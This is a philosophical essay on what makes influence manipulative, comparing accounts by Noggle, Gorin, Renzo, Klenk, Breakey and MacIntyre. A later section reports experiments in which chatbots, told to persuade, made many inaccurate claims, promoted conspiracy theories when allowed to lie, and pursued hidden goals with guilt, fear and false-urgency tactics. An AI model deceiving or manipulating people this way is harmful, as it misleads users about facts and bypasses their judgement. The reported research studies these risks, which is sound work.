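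To say how much something should count for, we need to know whose ideals apply. Noggle considers objective ideals but does not find them promising, because we have no procedure for deciding which information is relevant, and reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He also considers the target's own view of her ideals, but he chooses the influencer's view of them, partly by analogy with lying. You lie if you assert something you believe is false, even if it turns out to be true. He also thinks a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people cannot tell when they are breaking it, and they can at least tell whether they are trying to lead someone astray.

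This account explains why the same technique can be manipulative on one occasion and not on another. Suppose you describe starving children to a friend in vivid detail so that she will give their suffering the weight you think it deserves. Noggle says you have not manipulated her, even if your method was not rational. A fundraiser who gave the same description for a charity he privately thought useless would be manipulating her. Noggle would presumably also say that the doctor who uses a frame to help her depressed patient is offering a kind of counsel.

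Dr. Rasmussin is a manipulator on this account because he is trying to make a 10% risk alarm Ms. Jackson, though he presumably does not think it ought to alarm someone with her priorities. His aim does not make him one, since he sincerely thinks that she should not have the treatment. Gorin argues that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulators, who believe that good reasons support the behaviour they are trying to bring about. Noggle could reply that his ideals apply to people's beliefs, desires and emotions, not their behaviour.

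Whether James manipulates his cousin Jacques depends on what James believes, which Gorin does not specify. Mills's description of manipulation does not quite fit, because James never presents the non-existence of God as a good reason for suicide; Jacques already believes that it is one. Gorin therefore amends the description to include manipulators who exploit a mistake that the target is already making. On the amended account, James manipulates Jacques if he thinks it absurd to kill oneself because God does not exist. But if he agrees with Jacques that life is meaningless and only lacks the courage to act on it, he does not manipulate him, because he has told him what he takes to be the truth, even though he collects the money.

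Noggle accepts that people who influence others sincerely are not manipulating them. A racist who stirs up racial fears because he thinks they are warranted does not act manipulatively, just as an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat does not lie. Noggle still thinks the racist's beliefs are culpable in themselves, and that he may even be worse than someone who only pretends to hold them.

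The result is still strange from the listener's point of view. Suppose two recruiters for a sect each take a lonely student away for a weekend, keep her awake and repeatedly warn her that she will be damned. Only one recruiter believes in damnation, but the students come home equally frightened. Either student's parents would complain that the recruiter had manipulated their daughter without needing to ask what he believed, and his beliefs would be hard to discover anyway. Noggle admits that to know whether Smith manipulated Jones into being angry, we have to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have.

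The disagreement may partly be about what "manipulation" describes. Noggle deliberately starts from the manipulator's action, while Wood defines manipulation by its effect on how the target chooses. We could say that the sincere recruiter did not act manipulatively but damaged the student's reasoning as much as the insincere one would have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill suggests that we use the word inconsistently on this point. That may be because people sometimes use it to criticise the influencer and sometimes to describe what happened to the target. But to say that the recruiter damaged the student's reasoning, we need a standard that does not come from the recruiter.

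### Objective reasons and ideals

Jason Hanna holds that a manipulator actually makes the target's deliberation worse, not just worse in the manipulator's own view. Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that she "falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion", in ways that are typically or probably not in her self-interest. If those ideals are objective, her definition has the same implication for the student's recruiters. If there is no hell, the student's terror of it is unwarranted whether or not they were sincere.

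Noggle's own later account is also easiest to read this way. In a 2025 book, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. When the manipulator uses trickery, the mistake is a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. When the manipulator uses pressure, the mistake is akrasia, which means acting against your own judgement of what is best. For example, a father who buys an ice cream to stop his child's nagging, while thinking he shouldn't, makes a mistake even though he believes nothing false.

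Noggle thus describes trickery and pressure in the same terms, which most earlier accounts failed to do. But pressure may not always work through akrasia. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya, and she cares more about the friendship than about her plan, giving in may be the best thing she can do. Irving seems to have manipulated her, but it is hard to identify a mistake on her part.

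Renzo's version concerns reasons for action. In a 2025 article that the encyclopedia quotes, he says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons "in order to induce them to fall short". They can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo 2021) illustrates both with office politics. Someone might exploit your insecurity to make you oppose anti-discrimination policies, or persuade you to support them just to impress your boss.

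The addition of wrong reasons helps in Futile Treatment. If only Ms. Jackson's own interests count, she probably has good reason to accept the treatment, and the frame led her to the wrong choice. But if other patients' needs also count, perhaps she ought to refuse it and let someone younger benefit. Gorin's wide definition would then have trouble condemning the doctor, because he steered her towards the choice that the reasons support. Renzo can still condemn him, because she refused out of fear of dying, which is not why she ought to refuse.

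This does not tell us whether the other patients' needs count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo, like Hanna, still has to say which notion of reason he means. His answer can reverse the verdict on whether someone was manipulated. For example, a demagogue might frighten comfortable citizens into supporting the seizure of a minority's property, which makes the citizens richer. If their reasons are purely prudential, he may have helped them respond to those reasons, but if they also have moral reasons, he has made them fall far short of what their reasons require.

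An objective standard can also lead people to infer manipulation from choices they dislike. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many common sales practices as manipulative. According to the encyclopedia, Sarah Skwire objected that they called these practices manipulative because the customers' choices seemed irrational to them, and she accused them of contempt for people poorer than themselves. Whether or not her criticism is fair, people can make bad choices without being manipulated. Hanna and Renzo both guard against the inference by requiring that someone intended to influence the target in the relevant way, so a bad choice alone never shows manipulation.

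Gorin ultimately rejects even the wide definition, arguing that people can manipulate others with sound arguments for conclusions that good reasons support. But even if no standard of good reasoning captures all manipulation, we still need one to explain what goes wrong in the many cases where the target reasons badly.

### Exploiting agency instead of bypassing it

Renzo departs further than the others from the idea that manipulators bypass reason. He thinks a manipulator needs and uses the target's ability to act for reasons. Someone who knocks you unconscious or gets you too drunk to think may stop you from doing what you have reason to do, but Renzo says he has not manipulated you. A manipulator leaves you to reach the decision yourself, from misleading evidence or arguments he has produced for that purpose.

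In Renzo's main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb that will kill many innocent people. Bianca can kill Clint without significant sacrifice, and she reasonably believes that it is her duty. In a second version, no one deceives her, but an optical illusion caused by odd lighting misleads her. In a third, Al makes an honest and reasonable mistake about Clint and passes it on. Bianca deliberates equally well in all three versions, so Renzo concedes to Sarah Buss that manipulation need not damage a person's capacity for autonomous agency any more than other mistakes do.

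The difference is that in the first version Al uses Bianca's conscience and good sense to get Clint killed. In his 2025 article, Renzo argues that this is a special way of using someone as a means, because Al makes Bianca's rational agency, which Kantians want us to respect, serve his ends. This helps explain why people experience manipulation as a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Noggle can explain this by saying that manipulation induces mistakes. Renzo's example shows why one might doubt it, since the odd lighting leads Bianca into the same mistake as Al does without violating her.

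Renzo extends the argument to manipulation for the target's own good. When Irving lies to stop Tonya from going back to an abusive partner, he may want only what she wants for herself. But Renzo would say that Irving still imposes this end on her, because he does not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

Renzo's account fits some kinds of manipulation better than others. He contrasts Bianca with a child soldier whose recruiters implant new values in her, which he describes as bypassing her ability to make her own decisions. He doubts that the two cases belong to the same general kind and does not try to give a single analysis of both. So exploitation describes what Al did to Bianca, but bypass may still better describe what the psychologists did to Beth.

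The idea of exploitation also cannot replace a standard of good reasoning. In the third version, the honest Al relies on Bianca's deliberation too, as would anyone who gave her a true warning about a real bomber. To explain what the dishonest Al did that these people did not intend to do, we have to identify the standard he made her reasoning fall short of.

### How far a procedural standard gets

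The standard Bianca falls short of need not be controversial. She already believes it is wrong to kill innocent people, and she would leave Clint alone if she found out he was innocent. A procedural standard that requires accurate information and clear thinking can therefore explain how Al led her astray, without relying on any view about what is worth caring about. It can also explain why Ms. Jackson is mistaken to refuse, since refusing conflicts with her own priorities. The same goes for the theatregoer who turns back to check her stove and the father who buys the ice cream against his better judgement. Much everyday manipulation resembles these cases.

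The procedural standard also handles Jacques's case better than one might expect. He thinks a life without meaning would be little more than "a stretch of suffering and boredom", which is partly a prediction. Suppose he is wrong, and after a miserable year he would have taken up gardening and been fairly happy. Then he killed himself because of a false belief, and better-informed reflection would have stopped him. If James knew this, he took advantage of his cousin's ignorance as well as his despair.

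But Jacques might think that the pleasures of a godless life would be worthless even if he enjoyed them. In that case there may be no fact that would change his mind, and no conflict among his attitudes for reflection to remove. A defender of the procedural standard then has to say that James did not make him reason badly. That is not absurd, since James tried to bring about his cousin's death for money, which is terrible whether or not he also subverted his cousin's reason. Someone who insists that he did subvert it has to make the substantive claim that Jacques had good reason to live whatever he thought about the matter, which assumes that there are such reasons.

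Substantive judgments are also needed in less dramatic cases. No one can reflect on every fact, so informed reflection means reflection on the relevant facts. Dr. Rasmussin could have told Ms. Jackson both the survival rate and the mortality rate but not mentioned the other patient who would go without treatment. Whether she would then have been fully informed depends on whether the other patient has any bearing on what she ought to do.

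Emotions raise a similar problem. We could decide how much fear the threat behind the security bill warrants by asking how citizens would feel after calm reflection. But someone who thinks the danger calls for alarm can reply that calm people do not take it seriously enough, and the idea of good procedure does not show that she is wrong.

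## Can facts and sound arguments be used to manipulate?

On any standard of good reasoning, the bypass and subversion accounts imply that a person who reasons well from good reasons has not been manipulated. Gorin disagrees. He starts from Claudia Mills's idea that manipulators treat reasons as levers, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, or better. Gorin points out that a good reason can also work better than a bad one. Someone who does not care whether a reason is good will then use the good one, and the person he uses it on may reason perfectly well.

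### Election, Trust Me and Global Warming

Gorin calls the case of the doubting candidate who quotes Scripture "Election." He uses it only against the claim that manipulation always bypasses reason, and he grants that a defender of that claim can instead say that manipulation subverts reason.

Gorin gives two other cases against the wide definition of subversion, on which a manipulator keeps people from doing what good reasons support. In Trust Me, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. She would not believe it now, so he spends that time earning her trust by giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, making true claims that she can easily check, and criticising other people for lying. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie.

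Gorin thinks that if the woman read his journal a year later, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her the whole time. Yet he had engaged her reason fully and helped her to true beliefs and good choices. She even had good reason to trust him. The only reason not to was that he planned to lie to her later, which he never did.

In the Global Warming example, Candidate Green runs for president solely because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she cannot win by campaigning mainly on that, so she finds out from polling experts which issues voters care about, takes the popular side on everything except greenhouse gases, argues for it persuasively, and wins. She then pushes through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were also the correct ones, so that people who voted for her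 because of them were following good reasons.

### Deception, bad motives and the overall plan

A defender of the subversion account could say that these cases are simply deception. This reply works well for Election, since the voters' reasoning is flawed by any standard that requires accurate information.

It works for Global Warming too, though how easily depends on whether Green hid her climate policy or only how much it mattered to her, which Gorin doesn't specify. If she hid the policy, voters lacked a fact that would have changed many of their votes. If she published it but hid its importance to her, they knew all her policies but not her priorities. An informed voter would want to know the priorities too, because a president cannot do everything. The wide definition still fails, because if Green's climate policy was a good one, the people who voted for her did what good reasons supported,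 whatever she hid from them. A procedural standard does better because it depends on what the voters would have done with the missing information.

Trust Me is harder to treat as deception, because everything the man tells the woman is true. She does have a false belief about him, and his two months of good behaviour are misleading evidence for it, like the small bets a hustler lets his victim win. Gorin's claim that she had no reason to withhold her trust is also open to doubt. Suppose your accountant plans to empty your account on Friday but dies on Thursday. Your money was safe, but it seems you had a reason on Wednesday to move it, even if you didn't know it. If so, the woman had a reason to be wary of the man while he still meant to lie to her, and he kept her from acting on it.

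However, this only shows that something was wrong with her trust. If he also persuaded her, with a sound argument, to mend her roof before winter, nothing was wrong with that decision. Gorin also counts such choices as partly a product of manipulation.

In the roof example, it seems right to say that a sound argument from someone with bad motives is still just a sound argument, and that we should criticise the motives. The same seems true of a case in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, in which a politician who doesn't care about the environment notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. If she then protects it, the voters get what they voted for. Klenk calls this manipulation, but it could also be called opportunism, which democracies depend on a good deal.

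One could say instead that the politician's voters reasoned badly because they broke a rule against acting on insincere influence. Klenk objects that this is close to viciously circular, since manipulating people would then mean getting them to break a rule against being manipulated.

Blaming the motives does not help with Green, whose motives are rather admirable. It also leaves out the most disturbing part of Trust Me, that the man gave good advice as a means to something else. The best reply to that case is that the wrong lies in his plan, whose last step was to make the woman believe a lie. This explains why the journal would upset her: she would learn what he meant to do with her trust, even though she would find no flaw in the advice.

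A defender who gives this reply can still link manipulation to bad reasoning, but only more loosely. Manipulation would now include influence that is meant to lead to bad reasoning later, whether or not it does. Examining how well a person reasoned, or checking each argument she was given, would no longer be enough to establish whether she was being manipulated.

### Not caring whether the reasons are good

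Gorin instead concludes that the manipulators in these cases all "care only about the causal efficacy of reasons". An honest adviser and the man in Trust Me might give a friend the same argument, but the adviser gives it because it is a good argument, while the man gives it only because it will make her trust him. Gorin leaves the full theory to a companion essay, *Towards a Theory of Interpersonal Manipulation*, where he begins to sketch an account that can separate manipulative uses of good reasons from honest ones.

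Klenk turns a similar thought into a definition of manipulation as negligent influence. On his view, manipulators are careless about whether their method helps the other person see her reasons. He compares this with what Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is talking without regard for whether what you say is true. The main condition is counterfactual. If the method had not revealed any reasons to the other person, an honest persuader would have chosen a different one, while a manipulator would have used it anyway, as long as it worked.

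For Klenk, a method "reveals reasons" if it makes someone more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. Arguments can do this, and so can pictures and displays of emotion. A woman who begs her friend not to drive home drunk is therefore not careless if she is trying to get him to see the danger.

Klenk's account covers many kinds of influence. The man in Trust Me would have used flattery if it had earned trust faster. A teenager who nags for a phone isn't trying to reveal anything, and neither is someone who sulks without quite realising why. The account therefore includes pressure and unintended manipulation without a separate clause for either, which is difficult to do with a trickery account.

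Klenk also considers a rival view, which he associates with Gorin, that manipulators are careless about whether the *outcome* is reasonable for the other person. He rejects it because it counts too many people as manipulators. A marketer can put up a poster that accurately describes the benefits of a new medicine without caring about the aims of everyone who walks past. And a canteen manager may care a great deal whether children eat well and still manipulate them, because he gives no thought to whether they understand why they are choosing the salad.

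Klenk adds a second condition to his definition, that the method would in fact reveal reasons, and counts anyone who violates either condition as a manipulator. Taken literally, this includes a conscientious teacher whose explanation leaves the class more confused. The first condition expresses the idea better on its own, but it is very broad. It covers a barrister with a strong case who chooses the arguments she thinks the jury will accept, and who would have chosen others if they had been more likely to work. Klenk could reply that her manipulation is legitimate, as he says lovers' and parents' often is, because whether manipulation is wrong depends on the context. But then most of what people object to in manipulation has to come from the context.

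The definition may also be too narrow. The sect recruiter who sincerely believes in damnation is not careless about the student's reasons if he thinks terror will help her see them. Like Noggle's early account, Klenk's definition seems to imply that he does not manipulate her.

An account like Klenk's does not locate manipulation in what happens to the target's reasoning. Two doctors might hand out the same accurate leaflet, one because it is accurate and the other because it gets patients to sign the consent form. Their patients read the same words and think about them in the same way, but only the second doctor is a manipulator on Klenk's definition.

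### Sound arguments with something left out

People who care about the truth can also argue in a way that seems manipulative. In Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks that would be a mistake, so she deliberately leaves them out in case they mislead him.

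In Breakey's example of "rational manipulation", Anna uses good arguments to try to persuade Bob of something that she sincerely believes and thinks she can justify. But she suppresses accurate information because she knows he might treat it as important evidence on the other side. It also matters that Bob has no compelling reason to expect this, since otherwise he could look for the other side of the story elsewhere.

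Klenk's account does not clearly cover Anna, because she does care whether Bob sees the reasons she thinks are good. She leaves out the facts because she expects them to obscure those reasons. The subversion account does not clearly settle the case either. If Anna is right that the facts are irrelevant, Bob would still agree with her after informed and error-free reflection, and she has only spared him a mistake.

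Breakey answers that Bob was entitled to make the mistake, or at least to decide for himself whether it was one. Bob would not have agreed to the conversation on these terms, and Anna's method fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it cannot work if Bob understands what she is doing. She has also replaced his judgement with her own on a question that was his to settle. The result is not very secure either, since Bob may change his mind as soon as someone tells him the facts, and may trust Anna less afterwards.

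Breakey's view is persuasive, partly because it offers a way to decide which information is relevant. Information counts if, as far as the speaker can tell, the listener would find it relevant. Sunstein's officials, who announced that a risk would triple but left out how small it was, probably fail this standard, because they must have known that people would want the figure.

But Anna cannot owe Bob every fact he might find interesting. Breakey accepts that a speaker with limited time may concentrate on her best points, and that some settings put listeners on their guard. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep things from them, and customers know that a salesman will praise what he sells. In other settings, it is less clear what listeners should expect. A patient may expect her doctor to mention anything she would care about, while the doctor thinks his job is to recommend a treatment.

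The hardest cases involve listeners who reason badly. Breakey discusses Stephen John's argument that scientists may sometimes hide how science really works, because laypeople have an idealised picture of it and lose confidence in true conclusions, such as global warming, when they see the untidy reality. Breakey rejects this argument because it treats people's beliefs as instruments. Yet he also says that a scientist who leaves out pseudoscience does not manipulate a man who cannot tell it from science, even if the man thinks it highly relevant. The man has a reason to expect the omission, although he cannot appreciate that reason. So the listener's view of what is relevant does not always determine whether an omission is manipulative, and Breakey acknowledges that respect for people's epistemic autonomy "implies a substantive standard" of rationality.

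### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Experiments on AI persuasion are a good test of these accounts, because chatbots often persuade by supplying facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report the largest such study in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about political issues drawn from a set of 707. The researchers told each model to persuade the participant of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements of that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

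The models received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, more than under any other instruction. Two well-known psychological techniques, reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", moved opinion less than the basic instruction did. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people have feared most, added less than half a point on average.

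The researchers then counted checkable factual claims. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

A model that checked the claims against the web rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. It therefore made roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with about two otherwise. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated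 a shift of 15.9 points, with 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the persuasion did not come from the falsehoods. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

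One of the training methods comes very close to Klenk's definition. The researchers trained a model to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. At each turn the chatbot generated at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Whether or not a chatbot can care about anything, this procedure selects replies because they are likely to persuade, regardless of whether they are true or reveal a reason. Applied to open-source models, it increased persuasion by 2.32 points and slightly reduced the share of accurate claims, by 2.22 percentage points.

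Later studies partly support the finding about facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested newer models on 19,145 people, found that the same instruction to use information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models substantially less persuasive. Supplying many facts is evidently an effective way for a chatbot to persuade people, but not the only way.

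### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same technique can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model replied with evidence tailored to their reasons. After a September 2026 correction to the data, the main analyses include 2,044 believers. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

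A 2025 follow-up, *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why. The researchers assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the conversation. The conversation worked when the AI was brief, when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when participants knew that it aimed to change their minds. It failed only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. In a later version of *Just the Facts* (2026), the participants who had changed their minds overwhelmingly said that tailored facts, evidence and logic had persuaded them. Such self-reports can be wrong, but these agree with the experiment.

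This looks like rational persuasion at its best. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that a chatbot could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The model's instructions allowed it to lie. Arguing against a theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it, although it produced more of the large changes in belief. Participants rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative, and came away trusting AI more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found no sign that AI assistants were more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for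 false ones.

### An experiment on manipulation itself

Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it much as the bypass tradition does, as deliberately circumventing or impairing someone's capacity to reason. They used the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies covering public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

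The model had a hidden goal, such as getting participants to support a policy or to put more money into a risky fund. In one condition, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read information cards instead of talking to the model. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

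Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had asked for them and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet on public policy the two versions were about equally successful, and both did better than the cards. On investments and health, the explicitly manipulative version did better on only some measures. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, and attacks on other groups with more. These correlations are exploratory, and a model may use guilt when a conversation is already going badly.

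The results suggest that a chatbot does not need the familiar tactics of manipulation to change people's minds. But they do not show that the model persuaded people honestly when it avoided those tactics, because it still had a hidden goal and argued for one side. A person who came to the chatbot expecting balanced advice could make Breakey's complaint about it. The study cannot measure how much this one-sidedness mattered, because the information cards were also one-sided.

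### Did the chatbots bypass anyone's reason?

These chatbots did not literally bypass people's rational agency, so if they manipulated anyone, they did it through people's reasoning. People read arguments, replied to them and raised objections. In *Just the facts*, people changed their minds more if they scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, which Jonathan Baron regards as good reflection.

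The case for subversion is stronger, since many participants were reasoning from falsehoods. But suppose a chatbot gives a woman twenty claims in favour of a rent cap, seven of them false. If the thirteen true claims would have persuaded her on their own, she would still support the cap after learning which seven were false. The chatbot misinformed her, but by the standard of informed reflection it did not lead her to the wrong conclusion. The finding that inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion might seem to suggest that most participants were like her.

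It also fits the more worrying explanation that people responded to the number of claims and could not tell the true ones from the false ones. If so, twenty falsehoods might have impressed the woman just as much. This is more plausible because the truth had no consistent advantage in the conspiracy experiments.

Even so, she may not have reasoned badly. A nine-minute conversation with 22 claims presents a new one about every 25 seconds. Nobody can check claims at that rate, and it is often sensible to believe a source that seems well informed. Levy's defence of nudges applies here too, since she was responding to what looked like evidence, and the fault lay in what the chatbot gave her. A carelessness account describes that fault more directly than a bypass test does, at least for a chatbot that selects its replies by their predicted effect. For other chatbots, we would need to know whether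 they would have made the same claims if the claims had been false.

A defender of the procedural standard can suggest that a better test than counting falsehoods would be to tell people afterwards which claims were false and what the chatbot left out, and see whether they keep their new opinion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did something like this and found that corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief. That is good evidence that the chatbot had led those participants to a view they would not hold with better information. The method would be harder to apply to opinions about a rent cap, because supporters and opponents would disagree about which omitted facts to include.

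We could also tell people beforehand what the chatbot is trying to do, as Breakey's sunlight test suggests. The AI still weakened people's conspiracy beliefs when they knew it wanted to change their minds, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. This reduction does not prove that the undisclosed version was manipulative, because people may also discount a good argument once they know that the speaker wants something.

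### Changed beliefs and changed values

None of these experiments shows that a chatbot changed anyone's values. The conspiracy studies measured belief in factual claims, such as whether a government was behind an attack. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political positions, which depends on both beliefs and values. The woman who comes to support a rent cap would score higher on their scale whether she had only learned something about rents or had started to care more about tenants.

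Behaviour alone does not show whether an influence changed someone's beliefs or preferences. When a participant in Akbulut and colleagues' study stakes her bonus on a risky fund, she may have become more willing to take risks, or she may expect a higher return. The chatbots in the political experiments were most persuasive when they supplied information, so a reasonable guess is that they mostly changed what people believed. To find out, researchers would have to ask people separately what they expect a policy to do and how much they care about its effects.

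The difference matters for the procedural standard, which works well for factual beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues were able to have 466,769 claims checked for accuracy, and people who learn that a claim is false have a reason to reconsider whatever they based on it. If a chatbot had persuaded the woman to care more about tenants, there might be no false claim to correct.

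## Does the distinction survive if there are no moral facts?

Emotivists think that once the factual questions are settled, moral persuasion can only change what people care about. On their view, a man who says it is wrong to evict poor families is expressing disapproval and encouraging his listeners to share it, not stating a fact about evictions. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that if emotivism is true, there is no genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations.

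MacIntyre thought that people in modern societies largely behave as if emotivism were true, though he did not accept it as an account of what moral words mean. One character he uses to portray these societies is the bureaucratic manager, who, according to johnnyphilosophy's *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025), treats ends as neutral and cares only about efficiency. If this manager had to close a factory, he would ask which speech would keep the workers calm, not whether it gave them a good reason to accept the closure.

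### MacIntyre's argument

MacIntyre contrasts this attitude with Kant's ideal of treating people as ends. We can reconstruct his argument as follows:

1. To change someone's moral views without manipulating her, you have to offer her what you take to be good reasons and leave her to judge them.
2. A consideration is a good reason for a moral view only if it meets a standard whose authority does not depend on anyone's attitudes.
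3. If emotivism is true, morality has no such standards.
4. So if emotivism is true, nobody has any good reasons to offer for a moral view.
5. So if emotivism is true, every attempt to change someone's moral views is manipulative.

The last step does not follow as it stands, because the first premise only mentions what you *take* to be good reasons. If emotivism is true, Kant was wrong to think that his moral arguments met an impersonal standard. But he did think so, and it would be odd to conclude he was manipulating his students. The argument works better against people who believe emotivism and therefore think they have no good reasons to offer. That may be enough for MacIntyre, who worried about what happens to a society when people stop believing in moral reasons.

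The argument also threatens the distinction only when people try to change each other's views about what is right or good, which is only some of what people call manipulation. The estate agent who invents a rival couple makes no moral claim, and an emotivist can say as firmly as anyone else that the couple does not exist.

Even there, the argument depends on premise 2, its weakest. MacIntyre assumes that a reason cannot be good unless something beyond our attitudes makes it good. His opponents can reply that people have standards that distinguish good reasons from bad ones, even if those standards come from us.

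### Stevenson's two methods

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), one of the fullest defences of emotivism, Charles Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two neighbours who argue about a rent cap may disagree about whether it would reduce building, or they may agree about that but care about tenants to different degrees. For Stevenson, a rational method changes people's attitudes by changing their beliefs, as when one neighbour produces figures from a city that tried a cap. A persuasive method relies directly on the emotional force of words, for instance through a striking metaphor or a pleading tone of voice.

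An emotivist can therefore use psychology alone to distinguish two ways of changing someone's moral views. But this is not the distinction between manipulation and honest influence. If the neighbour invents the figures, he still works through beliefs, while a woman who begs her friend not to drive home drunk relies partly on her tone of voice. The emotivist can exclude the invented figures by requiring the beliefs to be true, but it is harder to say why the begging is acceptable. Stevenson did not think persuasive methods were always objectionable. He thought the choice of method was itself a moral question, so an emotivist answers it by expressing a further attitude.

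According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution, so that only nonrational methods could settle them, if anything could. Suppose the two neighbours agree on every fact about rent caps and still disagree about the policy. They could stop arguing and vote, but if they continue, they will have to try to influence each other's feelings, because neither has any more facts to offer.

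Stevenson's account of reasons gives MacIntyre more support. Stevenson allows a speaker to offer any factual statement as a reason for a moral judgement if the speaker thinks it likely to change the listener's attitude. A politician who knows that his audience dislikes foreigners could mention that the architect of a housing scheme was born abroad. This is true, and it may well turn people against the scheme, so in Stevenson's sense it is a reason. Yet the politician closely resembles Claudia Mills's manipulator, who treats reasons as causal levers. To answer MacIntyre, an emotivist has to explain how thinking that a reason is good differs from thinking that it will work.

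### Norms without moral facts

Later philosophers in this tradition, usually called expressivists, tried to explain this. Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), holds that when you call an action, belief or feeling rational, you express your acceptance of norms that permit it. Suppose a student's mother says that fear of hell is a bad reason to join a sect. She is expressing her acceptance of norms against joining a sect out of fear. She is not predicting that fear will fail to make people join, and she may know that it works extremely well.

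People can also accept norms about how to change one another's minds, such as a norm against keeping a student awake until she agrees with you. Gibbard recognises that making a normative claim is in a way demanding agreement, which raises the worry that normative discussion is a polite form of browbeating. But he also describes "Socratic influence", in which one person prompts another to work out the implications of what she already accepts. For example, you might ask a landlord who once resented a sudden rise in his own rent whether his tenants have the same complaint. He can answer that the cases are different, and you may have to agree with him.

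Simon Blackburn calls his expressivism quasi-realism because he wants to show that we can still talk about moral truth without believing in a special realm of moral facts. Suppose someone says that it would be fine to terrify lonely students if everyone approved of it. Blackburn treats this as a moral claim that we should reject. We object because of what it does to the students, who would be just as frightened if we approved. An expressivist can therefore say that terrifying them is wrong whatever anyone thinks. As Gary Jaeger explains, quasi-realists rely on a deflationary sense of truth, in which saying "it is true that this is wrong" adds nothing to saying "this is wrong".

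MacIntyre could object that an expressivist who defends a norm against terrifying people is only expressing one more attitude and trying to spread it. That is true, but she can do so without manipulating anyone. She may give her listeners accurate information and plenty of time, and want them to agree only if they find her case convincing. To call this manipulation, MacIntyre has to assume again that a reason can be good only if it rests on a standard independent of anyone's attitudes.

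Expressivists cannot justify norms of discussion to someone who rejects all of them, and I doubt moral realists can either. If a recruiter for the sect doesn't care about norms against terrifying people, he is unlikely to start caring when someone tells him those norms are objective facts. The realist can explain the recruiter's error as a failure to notice something that was there all along. The expressivist also says he is in error, but she can explain why only by pointing to what he does to the students and to norms he does not accept.

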